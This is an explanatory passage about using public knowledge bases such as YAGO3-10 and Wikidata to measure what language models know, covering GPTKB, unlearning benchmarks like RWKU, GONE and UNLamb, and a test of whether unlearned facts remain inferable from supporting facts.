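Researchers often work with an extract instead of a whole knowledge base. One common extract is YAGO3-10, which Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2018) describe in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, a paper on predicting missing links. YAGO3-10 keeps only the entities in YAGO3 that have at least ten relations each. It has about 123,000 entities and 37 relation types, and most of its triples give facts about people, such as citizenship, gender and profession.

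An entity therefore had to be in Wikipedia, because YAGO3 covered only entities found there, and it needed at least ten recorded relations. The second requirement also removes facts about the entities that remain. Suppose YAGO3 has 40 triples about a senator and four about her brother. The brother is left out, along with the triple that connects him to her. The path from the senator through her brother to their father is also lost, although YAGO3 itself contains every step.

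Models tend to know more about well-documented entities, so a test built from the extract wastes fewer questions on facts the model never knew. But models probably also know the most unlisted facts about these entities.

### A knowledge base drawn from a model

None of this yet shows that models know the facts the lists omit, and questions about listed facts can't show whether they do. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this limitation availability bias in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, and they avoided it by letting the model choose the topics.

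Hu and colleagues started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for triples about him. The model then picked out the named entities among the objects, and they asked it for triples about each of those. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology appeared after one step, Alan Turing after two and Kyoto after three. They stopped after ten layers, having asked about 5.8 million entities and received triples for 2.9 million of them. The resulting knowledge base, GPTKB, contains 101 million triples. The process took 27 hours, and the total cost, including trial runs, was $3,500.

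Hu and colleagues checked whether the entities were real by searching the web for a sample of 1,000 and having a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, judge the top five results for each. The model classed 74 per cent of the subjects as verifiable, 9 per cent as plausible and 17 per cent as unverifiable. Only 37 per cent of subjects had a match in Wikidata.

Out of 100 subjects, 74 are verifiable and 37 have a match. If all 37 matched subjects are verifiable, then 74 − 37 = 37 verifiable subjects have no match. If all 26 unverifiable subjects have a match, only 11 verifiable ones do, and the other 63 have none. So between 37 and 63 per cent of the subjects are real entities without a match. The figure is probably near the lower end, since most things in Wikidata are mentioned somewhere on the web.

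In a separate check of 2,000 subjects, Hu and colleagues compared names and found a Wikidata entry with exactly the same name for 24 per cent and one with a similar name for a further 6.5 per cent. The total of 30.5 per cent is somewhat below the 37 per cent with a match reported above, and would raise the minimum without a match to 43.5 per cent. But comparing names can miss entities that Wikidata lists under another name. GPTKB has separate entries for "Elbe", "River Elbe", "river Elbe", "Elbe River" and "The Elbe River", all for the same German river, and an unusual variant may find no match. A name can also match an entry for something else. The earlier minimum of 37 per cent is therefore for verifiable names without a match, and the share of real entities missing from Wikidata could be smaller.

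The unmatched names come mostly from the later layers. In the first five layers, 80 per cent of entities were verifiable and 78 per cent were in Wikidata, so the share that was verifiable but missing from Wikidata could be as low as 2 per cent. By the tenth layer, about 70 per cent were still verifiable, but little more than 20 per cent were in Wikidata. The later layers also contain more invented entities, such as the fictional characters "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", which the model produced by counting upwards.

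A model can also name a real entity without knowing any facts about it. When the second model judged 1,000 triples against search results, it rated 31 per cent true, 61 per cent plausible, 1 per cent implausible and 7 per cent false. Many of the plausible triples may be true, but the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted them. The 31 per cent rated true could in principle all concern the 37 per cent of subjects that Wikidata does list. The ratings therefore don't show that the model holds any true triples about entities missing from Wikidata.

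Direct comparisons give better evidence for the other kinds of gap, though on a small scale. Of GPTKB's 41 triples about Vannevar Bush, more than ten weren't in Wikidata. These included his affiliation with the US government and his part in inventing hypertext. They also included his number of children, which was off by one. GPTKB also uses relations that Wikidata doesn't have, such as historical significance (342,000 triples), art style (84,000) and hobbies (24,000).

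GPTKB isn't a complete record of what the model knows either. Hu and colleagues repeated the question about Bush 100 times. In the largest group of similar runs, 52 in all, each run returned about 21 triples, but together they returned 79 different ones. Some of these restate the same fact, but a single run clearly misses many facts. The number of triples also depended partly on the prompt, which suggested how many to give based on how well known the entity was. About 860,000 entities have ten triples and 66,000 have 50, round numbers that are unlikely to reflect how much the model knows. The model was also poor at listing facts in both directions. Of 318,000 triples naming someone's spouse, only 8,000 had a counterpart with the two people reversed.

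### Newer models and clearer names

Later versions of GPTKB remove some of these doubts. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) changed the method to distinguish names from the things they refer to, giving each entity an identifier and a short description. For each new name, the model is given the triple it came from and the most similar existing entries, and decides whether it refers to one of them. "The Big Apple" is merged with New York City, while Munich the city and *Munich* the film stay separate. In a human check, 94.5 per cent of decisions to merge names and 97.5 per cent of decisions to keep them apart were correct.

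| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Verifiable entities | 74% | 85.3% | 96% |
| Entities in Wikidata | 37% | 43% | 63.2% |
| Verifiable but unmatched, at least | 37% | 42% | 33% |
| Triples rated true | 31% | 75.5% | 94.5% |
| Triples rated plausible | 61% | 5% | 2.5% |
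| Triples rated false | 7% | 19.5% | 2% |

The ratings for GPTKB 2.0 come from people who checked 200 entities and 200 triples against the web. An automatic check of 1,000 gave similar results, with 92.3 per cent of entities verifiable and 92.8 per cent of triples true. Without the subject's description, the automatic judge rated only 80 per cent of triples true. Ambiguous names may therefore have lowered the ratings of the earlier versions too.

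With more triples rated true, it becomes much harder to attribute them all to subjects that Wikidata lists. In v1.5, the 43 per cent of subjects that are listed would have to account for 75.5 per cent of the triples, so they would need at least four times as many triples each as unlisted ones. In GPTKB 2.0 they would need ten times as many. Well-known subjects probably do have more triples, but a tenfold difference seems unlikely. Recent models therefore probably hold many true facts about entities that Wikidata lacks. The exact number is uncertain because the share of entities new to Wikidata is estimated from a sample of 1,000.

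### Filling Wikidata's empty slots with GPT-3

GPTKB tests whether a model produces facts that a knowledge base lacks without being asked for those particular facts. Veseli and colleagues instead took subjects in Wikidata that had no object for a relation, such as a book with no recorded language, and considered whether GPT-3 could supply the missing object.

GPT-3's answers were too unreliable to add to Wikidata unfiltered. Over 22 relations, they were right 53 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-4's were right 49 per cent of the time. But GPT-3's output also included the probability of each answer's first token, so Veseli and colleagues kept only answers whose probability was above a cut-off. They set the cut-off separately for each relation, using facts already in Wikidata. Human raters then searched the web to check 800 of the new statements, and judged about 90 per cent to be correct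 or likely correct. On this basis, GPT-3 could have added 27 million statements to Wikidata, at an estimated cost of $168,000.

Three relations account for 96 per cent of the total: the language of a written work (18.2 million), the languages a person speaks (4.1 million) and a person's native language (3.9 million). A model can often guess these without knowing anything about the subject, for example by inferring a book's language from its title or supposing that someone called Giuseppe speaks Italian. Veseli and colleagues suspect that the model guessed many of the answers from names. The results were far worse where guessing is harder. Even after the cut-off, raters accepted 24 per cent of the answers about who owns something and 14 per cent of those about capitals.

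So the 27 million statements are better evidence of what GPT-3 can work out than of what it has stored. Both can threaten privacy, but removing a stored fact doesn't stop the model from guessing it from a name.

### Listed facts that models don't recognise

Knowledge bases also list many facts that models don't know. The three models tested by Gekhman and colleagues gave the right answer straight away to only about a fifth of the questions drawn from Wikidata. In Sahu and colleagues' True-or-False test, these gaps varied by subject. The test scored each entity by the share of its triples that the model accepted. On two graphs of general knowledge, T-REx and WD50K, most entities scored 1, meaning the model accepted every triple listed for them. On the political and pharmaceutical graphs, the most common score was 0.

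Three smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, did worse. Before any extra training, they averaged just under 50 out of 100 across the five graphs, and Llama 3 8B scored only 17.8 on the pharmaceutical graph.

Sahu and colleagues found that entities with more triples tend to have higher scores, presumably because text about them is more common. The trend was weak on T-REx, whose entities all appear in Wikipedia. They also found that neighbouring entities have similar scores, which suggests that a model may fail on whole groups of related entities in a list. However, part of this similarity comes from the measure itself, because the triple that connects two neighbours counts towards both scores. On a graph where most entities score 1, neighbours will also have similar scores by chance.

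They then predicted an entity's score from its neighbours, with a typical error of 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could use these predictions to decide which listed facts to check first, but they don't cover facts outside the list.

### Knowledge that questioning never surfaced

Some of a model's knowledge may never come up, however long researchers question the model. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much, using a method related to the one for counting missing museums. It uses the model's answers where that method uses edits.

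They asked a model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, and 3,000 times to name 50 human diseases. They discarded any answer they couldn't find in an outside database (Wikipedia and two mathematical sources for theorems, a medical catalogue for diseases) and merged different names for the same item. Then they counted how many items came up exactly once (n₁), exactly twice (n₂), and so on.

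If they asked the same number of questions again, the expected number of new items would be roughly

n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + …

If 100 items were seen once, 40 twice, 20 three times and 10 four times, the estimate is 100 − 40 + 20 − 10 = 70 new items. The reasoning is the same as before, because items seen only once suggest that others were narrowly missed.

Li and colleagues wanted to predict the results of asking 100 times as many questions. The simple formula is unreliable at that scale because it multiplies each successive term by a higher power of 100, so small random variations in the counts dominate the result. They used a smoothed version, which reduces these multipliers and ignores items seen more than six, eight or ten times.

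GPT-4o named 702 different theorems and was estimated to know 1,189. The older GPT-3.5 named more, 868, but was estimated to know fewer, 1,064. Counting only what a model has said so far can therefore give the wrong answer about which of two models knows more. Li and colleagues say that models typically express 20 to 50 per cent of what they know. But in their own figures for theorems and diseases, the share ranged from 19 to 100 per cent, and 21 of the 36 values were above 50.

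The estimates held up well when Li and colleagues used part of the answers to predict the rest, but this only tested predictions up to three times as far ahead as the data. The researchers chose to look 100 times ahead partly because the estimates stop growing after about 80. But the formula makes the estimates level off whatever the model knows, so a flat curve doesn't show that they have reached the model's full knowledge. For instance, if the formula uses counts up to eight, the weights on n₁, n₂ and n₃ approach 8, −28 and 56 as the number of future questions increases, and never go beyond those values.

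Some of the totals are also hard to believe. The estimate is 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 241 for DeepSeek-V3, but 1,331 for a version of Llama with only 3 billion parameters. The large models almost certainly know more mathematics than that. They probably repeat the same famous theorems when given the same request, which leaves few rare items from which to extrapolate. Clearer instructions and longer lists also raised the estimates. Li and colleagues are estimating how many items one particular prompt would eventually bring out, and a different prompt might bring out others.

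A more basic problem with using the method to check a public list is that it counts an item only if an outside database confirms it, so the estimate leaves out whatever those databases lack. The estimate is also only a number, so a researcher who learns that GPT-4o could name another 487 theorems still doesn't know which ones to ask about.

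## How are public knowledge bases used in unlearning tests?

Many researchers draw their questions for unlearning tests from a public source such as Wikidata or Wikipedia. The source can supply up to three things: the target facts that the model should forget, the material for wording the questions, and neighbouring facts, which are closely related to the targets but should be kept. For example, a model that has to forget the novelist Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

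*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain its benchmark, a fixed set of questions and scoring rules for comparing unlearning methods. Two newer benchmarks take facts from Wikidata. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) includes questions about chains of facts as well as single facts. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) compares rare facts with popular ones in a benchmark called UNLamb.

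| | RWKU | GONE | UNLamb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by | Jin and colleagues | Dahal and colleagues | Borisiuk and colleagues |
| Public source | Wikipedia | Wikidata and ConceptNet | Wikidata |
| Targets | 200 famous people | Single triples | Single triples about obscure or popular subjects |
| Wording of questions | GPT-4, from Wikipedia passages | DeepSeek-V3, from triples | Ready-made questions from an older dataset |
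| Neighbouring facts | Facts about pages that the person's page links to | Other facts about the same subject | Facts with the same subject or the same answer |
| Did the model know the facts? | Kept questions that Llama 3 8B could answer | Filtered for questions that the models could answer | Taught the models every fact first |

### Forgetting a whole person

To build RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), Jin and colleagues started with an online ranking of famous people and kept the 200 whose Wikipedia pages had the most views. They used GPT-4 to write questions from passages on those pages, discarded the questions Llama 3 8B couldn't answer, and checked the rest by hand.

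This left 13,131 probes of what the model should forget. They include 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 ordinary questions and 6,984 questions designed to elicit answers that ordinary questions may not, for example by asking in French or telling the model to play a historian. Another 11,379 probes cover neighbouring facts.

All three benchmarks score answers by ROUGE-L recall, which is the largest share of the expected answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. The score is 1 (or 100 per cent) if all the words appear in that order.

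Before unlearning, Llama 3 8B scored 79.6 per cent on RWKU's forget probes. Gradient ascent reduced this to 41.9 and negative preference optimisation to 26.2. Some methods' scores depended heavily on how the probes were worded. When Jin and colleagues trained the model to reply that it didn't know, its score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on ordinary questions, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. A test with ordinary questions alone would have made this method look far more successful than it was.

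The check on prior knowledge used one model, so it is weak evidence about others. Phi-3 Mini, a smaller Microsoft model, scored only 51.8 before any unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered its score to 21.6, about half of Llama's 41.9, but Phi-3 had also started much lower. Phi-3 lost 58 per cent of its starting score and Llama lost 47 per cent, a much smaller gap than the one between their final scores.

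RWKU comes without a forget set. Jin and colleagues argue that handing over sensitive text to have it removed could leak it again, and that nobody can find every training document that mentions a famous person. They had the model write texts about each person and trained it to forget those. For comparison, they also used the person's Wikipedia page as the text to forget. With gradient ascent, training on either kind of text removed about the same amount of knowledge from Llama, but the score on neighbouring facts fell from 90.7 to 79.0 with the model's texts and to 68.1 with Wikipedia's. Jin and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia pages contain a lot of irrelevant material, while the model's texts are closer to what it has memorized.

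In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a related explanation, that trying to remove facts a model never learned itself causes damage. They used invented authors to control which facts the model had seen. In one run they applied gradient ascent to 100 question-and-answer pairs the model had learned. In another they added 100 pairs it had never seen. After 60 steps, the average probability of the right answer to questions about other authors had fallen from 0.995 to 0.658 in the first run and to 0.412 in the second. The answers themselves differed less, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.640 and 0.609. If the public source also supplies the forget set, checking what a model knows therefore matters for the training as well as for the score.

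### One triple from Wikidata to a score

GONE grew out of a project that Dahal and Xiong presented at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop in *How Well Do LLMs Unlearn Facts?* They proposed testing Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on facts from Wikidata and ConceptNet, using direct, paraphrased and multi-hop questions. Their example was the triple (Einstein, won, Nobel Prize). A model that has unlearned it should fail to answer "What award was Einstein honored with?" but should still identify Einstein as a physicist.

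The finished benchmark by Dahal and colleagues has 212 entities and 1,614 forget probes. Its targets use seven Wikidata relations, including director, citizenship, producer and capital. For example, the triple (*Jaws*, director, Steven Spielberg) uses the director relation. Entities must have at least 12 sitelinks, a threshold *Jaws* easily meets. Sitelinks are links from a Wikidata entry to pages about the same thing on Wikipedia and its sister sites.

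DeepSeek-V3 then writes questions according to fixed instructions. Each must be short and have one natural answer, and that answer must not appear in the question. For *Jaws*, the questions might be:

- Direct: "Who directed the film *Jaws*?"
- Paraphrase: "Which filmmaker was the director of *Jaws*?"
- Inverse: "Which film about a man-eating shark did Steven Spielberg direct?"
- Two hops: "Of which country is the director of *Jaws* a citizen?"
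- Three hops: "What is the capital of the country of which the director of *Jaws* is a citizen?"
- Retained fact: "In what year did *Jaws* come out?"

The retained fact must come from a different family of relations, and no path of three links or fewer in Wikidata may connect its answer to Spielberg, presumably not counting the path through *Jaws* itself. These conditions are meant to keep facts that nobody could use to reconstruct the target.

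The unlearning training uses only the direct question. The model then answers all the questions, and its unlearning score is 1 minus the average ROUGE-L recall. If it replies "Steven Spielberg" to the direct question, the recall is 1 and the unlearning score is 0. "I don't know" gives an unlearning score of 1. "Steven Soderbergh" gives 0.5 because it shares a first name with the right answer, so the metric counts it as half recalled. "Not Steven Spielberg" would count as full recall.

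The table gives results for questions in ordinary form. NEDS, Dahal and colleagues' own method, uses negative preference optimisation (NPO) on the target and ordinary training on up to ten neighbouring facts so that the model keeps them.

| Model and method | Direct | Inverse | Multi-hop | Recall of retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
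| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3 8B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B, before unlearning | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| Mistral 7B, NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Mistral 7B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

After gradient ascent, Mistral almost never answered direct questions correctly, but it did as well as before on inverse questions. For example, it would fail to say who directed *Jaws* but could still name *Jaws* as Spielberg's shark film. Testing whether a model has lost even one triple therefore takes several questions.

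The scores before unlearning also cast doubt on the filter for prior knowledge. Dahal and colleagues say they kept only questions that the models answered correctly, but the untouched Mistral scores 0.582 on the multi-hop questions, which means its recall was only 0.418. Gradient ascent raises the score to 0.778, a loss of 47 per cent of that recall. The problem is much smaller for Llama.

The right answer can remain probable even after a perfect score. In a separate measurement on Llama, Dahal and colleagues found that NEDS only reduced the average probability of the right answer to direct questions from 0.943 to 0.786. The average may have stayed high partly because some later words are easy to predict from earlier ones, such as "Spielberg" after "Steven". Still, the result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that NEDS removes knowledge rather than hiding it.

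The multi-hop questions in GONE test whether a model can still use a fact that it no longer states. They don't test whether someone could work the fact out from others, so they don't evaluate deep unlearning, as Dahal and colleagues say they do. In the Ron and Ginny Weasley example, a supporting path goes around the target, since someone can learn who their father is and infer that they are siblings. In GONE, the target is usually one of the links in the chain. A model that answers "the United States" to the two-hop question about *Jaws* has not revealed who directed it. The model may not even retain that fact, because a guess that an American film had an American director is often right.

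Dahal and colleagues use ConceptNet only as an extra check in the benchmark, without multi-hop questions, because its triples, such as what an object is used for, often have several right answers. They found these facts harder to remove than Wikidata's and concluded that commonsense knowledge lies deeper in the model's parameters. The model may also be able to infer some answers from an object's name, such as what a bread knife is for.

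### More ways to ask

Wikidata triples can support other kinds of reasoning. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from MQuAKE, an older set of questions built on Wikidata. They had GPT-4o write questions with six logical forms. One form follows a chain, as in GONE. Another gives several candidates and lets the model eliminate the wrong ones, and a third works backwards from a consequence that didn't happen. They report the share of its original accuracy that a model lost.

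One method, which subtracts a set of weight changes from the model, removed 63.5 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on chain questions but only 27.6 per cent on backward ones. Qian and colleagues conclude that tests limited to direct and chain questions can substantially overestimate unlearning. Another method, PALU, showed the opposite pattern, removing 21.0 per cent on direct questions, 11.3 per cent on chains and 78.6 per cent on elimination. A model that fails an elimination question may have lost the fact or become worse at elimination.

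### Are popular facts harder to remove?

UNLamb contains about 11,600 questions from PopQA, an existing dataset in which each question comes from a Wikidata triple. Borisiuk and colleagues sorted the questions by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. In the main experiments, models had to forget either the least popular tenth or the most popular tenth. Because page views measure the popularity of the subject, an obscure detail about a film star counts as a popular fact.

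On the largest sets, which cover the least and most popular 15 per cent of questions, the original Llama 3 8B scored 0.051 on rare facts and 0.536 on popular ones. Borisiuk and colleagues therefore trained every model on the whole collection before unlearning, which raised these scores to 0.973 and 0.999. This ensures that the larger model can answer the questions, but it weakens their claim to study knowledge that models acquired naturally. About 95 per cent of the final score on rare facts came from this extra training, compared with 46 per cent for popular facts. If unlearning then affects the two groups differently, popularity may be the reason, or recently taught facts may be easier to remove than older ones.

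Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are markedly harder to unlearn and that removing them does more damage. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B with a tenth of the facts are less clear:

| Method | Rare facts still recalled | Other facts recalled | Popular facts still recalled | Other facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
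| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |

Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, removed hardly any popular facts. But gradient ascent and NPO removed far more of the popular facts than of the rare ones, so the greater damage to other facts doesn't by itself show that popular facts are harder to remove cleanly. For each point that NPO took off the forget score, recall of other facts fell by 0.26 points when removing rare facts and 0.27 when removing popular ones. With gradient ascent, the drop was twice as large for popular facts, at 0.72 points against 0.36.

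Rare and popular facts are best compared between runs that did equal damage to the model's other knowledge. Borisiuk and colleagues varied how much weight gradient difference gives to the retain set. At a weight of 0.3, recall of other facts was 0.94 whether the model was unlearning rare or popular facts. It still recalled 0.77 of the rare facts and 0.68 of the popular ones, so popular facts were slightly easier to remove at that setting. At 0.4, it recalled 0.80 of the rare facts and 0.92 of the popular ones. In Llama, the main difference seems to be that recall of popular facts changes more abruptly with the settings.

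Gemma 7B fits the researchers' conclusion better. Gradient ascent reduced its score on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85, but on rare ones from 0.46 to 0.25. However, even after the extra training, its starting score was much lower on rare facts than on popular ones.

### The case for a public source

Public sources have practical advantages because anyone can look up a Wikidata triple and dispute it, or find out that a question has two right answers. With a list that a model produced about itself, a critic would first have to work out which entries are true.

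A public list also lets researchers put the same questions to every model. Two unlearning methods tested on different facts are hard to compare, because one set may have been easier to forget. Models may still differ in how well they know the listed facts, as Phi-3's low starting score on RWKU shows, but researchers can measure the starting score and correct for it.

Cost is another reason to use public knowledge bases. Wikidata already contains the triples, and a language model can turn each into a question for very little money. Borisiuk and colleagues didn't need to write questions, and a full round of training, unlearning and scoring took them about 12 hours on one processor. Models have also probably been trained on many of these facts, since Wikipedia and Wikidata are common in training data, as Wei and colleagues point out.

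A public knowledge base resembles the sources an outsider could consult when trying to get information out of a model. Outsiders have to know what to ask about, and they will often start with Wikipedia. A fact they would not think to ask about may pose less risk than one on a well-known page.

This last argument is strongest for famous people, but their public facts least need protecting because the stranger could read the page. A private person's former husband knows names and places that no encyclopedia lists, and can ask the model about them. Dahal and colleagues argue that even little-known people have enough connections, such as an employer and a location, for a method like theirs to work. But their requirement of 12 sitelinks excludes almost all such people from the test.

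### Conclusions that survive an incomplete source

How much a gap in a knowledge base matters depends on whether a conclusion requires some of the facts or all of them. If a model still answers a listed question after unlearning, the method has failed on that fact, even if the knowledge base omits others. To estimate how much a model has forgotten on average, researchers need a reasonably typical sample. They need the full list only to claim that the model retains none of the facts.

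RWKU works best as a sample of what a model knows about a person. The model writes the texts used for unlearning, and the Wikipedia questions come in afterwards, so the test can show how far forgetting extends to facts that nobody chose for the training. But it has only about 14 ordinary questions per person. A low score for Stephen King, for example, supports the conclusion that the model has lost most of what Wikipedia pages typically say about him, but not that it has forgotten him altogether.

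Asking many questions about an entity doesn't show that they cover everything the model knows about it. *Opt-Out* (2024) introduced a dataset with 15,651 forget questions about 20 popular entities, or roughly 780 each, and claimed that this enables the complete removal of all knowledge about an entity.

UNLamb depends less on having a complete knowledge base, because comparing rare facts with popular ones requires only a fair sample of each. Missing facts matter more when it measures side effects. Only about 200 questions in each comparison share a subject with a forgotten fact, so the model could lose many other facts about those subjects without the test detecting it.

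For GONE, a gap in Wikidata is most serious when choosing which facts should survive unlearning. Suppose the target is a woman's citizenship and her father's name is a candidate for a fact to retain. If Wikidata lists his citizenship, the search for short paths finds the connection and rejects the candidate. If Wikidata doesn't list it, his name can be accepted as unrelated. The model may still know his citizenship, so a method can get credit for preserving a fact that helps someone infer the target.

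Researchers can therefore use GONE to judge whether a model still states or uses a particular triple, but not whether the triple can be inferred. Judging that would require a list of the paths around each target, which Wei and colleagues tried to extract from YAGO3-10.

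## What did a test built on the public knowledge base YAGO3-10 find?

Wei and colleagues presented their test at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They used five unlearning methods to remove target facts from two language models, then searched each changed model for other facts from which someone could still infer the targets. YAGO3-10 supplied the targets and the entities and relations that the search could cover. Across 40 combinations of model, method and training settings, unlearning always looked less successful when the test included these supporting facts than when it checked only the target.

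### Inferability as a matter of degree

Wu and colleagues had already defined deep unlearning with fixed logical rules, but evidence often suggests a fact without proving it. Suppose a model no longer outputs the name of a company's chief executive, but still outputs that a certain woman oversees its operations, attends its board meetings and signs executive decisions. Together, these facts make it a good guess that she is the chief executive, though none of them proves it.

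Wei and colleagues therefore use a function f, which takes a set of triples, along with the model's confidence in each, and returns a number for how strongly they support a target fact e. Let G be the graph of all the triples that the model still holds after unlearning. The method achieves γ-knowledge unlearning of e if

f(G, e) ≤ γ,

where γ is the highest inferability that the researcher will accept. The result also depends on whose reasoning f represents, because a detective can infer more from the same facts than a casual reader.

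Nobody can compute f(G, e) exactly, because researchers can't read all of G out of the model and no person or program recognises every possible inference. So Wei and colleagues replace G with a supporting subgraph, which contains the paths they can find from the target's subject to its object. They replace f with ratings from another language model, the judge.

### How the search works

Suppose that YAGO3-10 lists a footballer called Rossi, and that the target is (Rossi, lives in, Turin). The search has four steps:

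1. The program looks up the entities within three hops of Rossi in YAGO3-10, leaving out Turin. It pairs Rossi with each of them and asks the model about every relation in the knowledge base. It keeps a triple, such as (Rossi, plays for, Juventus), if the model answers Yes and the entropy of the answer is at most 1 bit.
2. It does the same for each entity it has just reached. From Juventus, for example, it might reach the club's stadium.
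3. It asks the model about every relation that could lead to Turin from Rossi or from any entity reached so far. This might add (Juventus, is located in, Turin).
4. It deletes all triples that don't lie on a route from Rossi to Turin.

The remaining routes each contain one, two or three facts. The one-fact routes include the target itself, if the model still affirms it, and any other relation between the same two entities, such as (Rossi, was born in, Turin).

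A complete search would take very many questions. YAGO3-10 has about 1.08 million triples and 123,182 entities, so an entity has between 17 and 18 links on average. Its three-hop neighbourhood can easily contain thousands of other entities. With 3,000 candidates and 37 relations, the first step alone would take 111,000 questions. But Wei and colleagues report that building a subgraph took about 20 seconds per target. They describe the search as breadth-limited, so it presumably tries only some of the candidates, although their published algorithm sets no such limit.

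The search also follows relations in only one direction, from the target's subject towards its object, so it misses some very ordinary inferences. Suppose the target is that two people are married, and the model knows that both are parents of the same child. In YAGO3-10, the arrows run from parent to child, so the search can go from one spouse to the child but not from the child to the other spouse. It would also miss the Weasley siblings' shared father, because both arrows start from Arthur, not from Ron.

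### From a judge's ratings to a score

The judge is o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained for step-by-step reasoning. It receives the target and the subgraph, with an entropy for each triple, and rates how inferable the target is on a scale from 0 (no logical path) to 5 (strong support). A rating of 3 or more means someone could reasonably infer the target.

The instructions tell the judge to give a 5 if a single confident triple states the target or something very similar. Several confident chains of two or three facts can also earn a 5, while one to three uncertain chains earn a 3. The judge must treat every triple as true and use no other knowledge.

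Wei and colleagues turn these ratings into an unlearning effectiveness score, or judge-based score:

score = average over all targets of (rating before − rating after) / rating before.

If one target's rating falls from 5 to 4, another's stays at 5 and a third's falls from 4 to 2, the relative falls are 0.20, 0 and 0.50, and the score is their mean, 0.23. The maximum score is 1, which requires every rating to fall to 0. A negative score means that, on average, the targets became easier to infer after unlearning.

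They calculated the score twice for each run, first showing the judge only the target triple and then the whole supporting subgraph. The second score will tend to be lower almost by design, because extra evidence shouldn't make a target harder to infer, and ratings before unlearning have little room to rise when the model already knows the targets. So the size of the gap is more informative than its existence.

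### Models, methods and side effects

Wei and colleagues tested the instruction-following versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, though they name Llama 3.1, a slightly later version, in their question template and code. Each model had its own 200 targets, chosen from the YAGO3-10 triples that it confidently affirmed at the start. They chose the wording of the questions using 740 triples, ten true and ten false for each of the 37 relations.

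The five methods were gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO), random labels, NegGrad+ and SCRUB. The random labels method trains the model on the forget set with random tokens in place of the correct ones. NegGrad+ is a weighted form of gradient difference. SCRUB trains the model so that its outputs differ from those of a frozen copy of the original on the forget set and match them on the retain set.

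The researchers ran each method on all of the model's parameters and also with LoRA, a technique that uses less compute by training a small number of added parameters. They presented the targets either as plain sentences or as the same kind of Yes, No or Unknown question they later used for testing.

To measure side effects, the researchers sampled 2,000 triples from the neighbourhood of the targets but outside the supporting subgraphs. Local consistency is the share of these on which the model gave the same answer before and after unlearning. Methods that used only the forget set ran for up to ten rounds of training, and the other two for up to five. The researchers kept the last round in which local consistency exceeded 0.8, or the most consistent round if none did.

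### How much difference did supporting facts make?

The table shows eight of the 40 runs. The column for supporting triples gives the share of the original subgraph that the model still affirmed after unlearning.

| Model, training format and method | Score, target only | Score, with supporting facts | Supporting triples kept | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sentences, gradient ascent (all parameters) | 0.157 | 0.076 | 0.257 | 0.951 |
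| Llama, sentences, SCRUB (LoRA) | 0.211 | 0.033 | 0.329 | 0.997 |
| Llama, questions, NPO (LoRA) | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| Llama, questions, SCRUB (all parameters) | 0.959 | 0.658 | 0.236 | 0.145 |
| Qwen, sentences, gradient ascent (all parameters) | −0.020 | −0.093 | 0.977 | 0.964 |
| Qwen, sentences, NegGrad+ (all parameters) | 0.702 | 0.534 | 0.489 | 0.848 |
| Qwen, questions, NPO (LoRA) | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
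| Qwen, questions, SCRUB (all parameters) | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.043 | 0.607 |

In the first row, gradient ascent's score drops from 0.157 to 0.076 when the supporting facts are counted. For a target that starts with a rating of 5, this means an average fall of about 0.4 points instead of about 0.8, so gradient ascent achieved little by either measure.

Wei and colleagues stress the relative reductions, which were at least 20 per cent in most settings and over 30 per cent in more than half. A relative reduction can be large even when the method hardly worked to begin with. In one Llama run, for example, the score for random labels fell by 74 per cent, from 0.027 to 0.007. Across all 40 runs, the two scores differed by about 0.09 on average, with differences ranging from less than 0.01 to 0.30. The researchers used a single random seed, so the smallest differences might not reappear in a second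 run.

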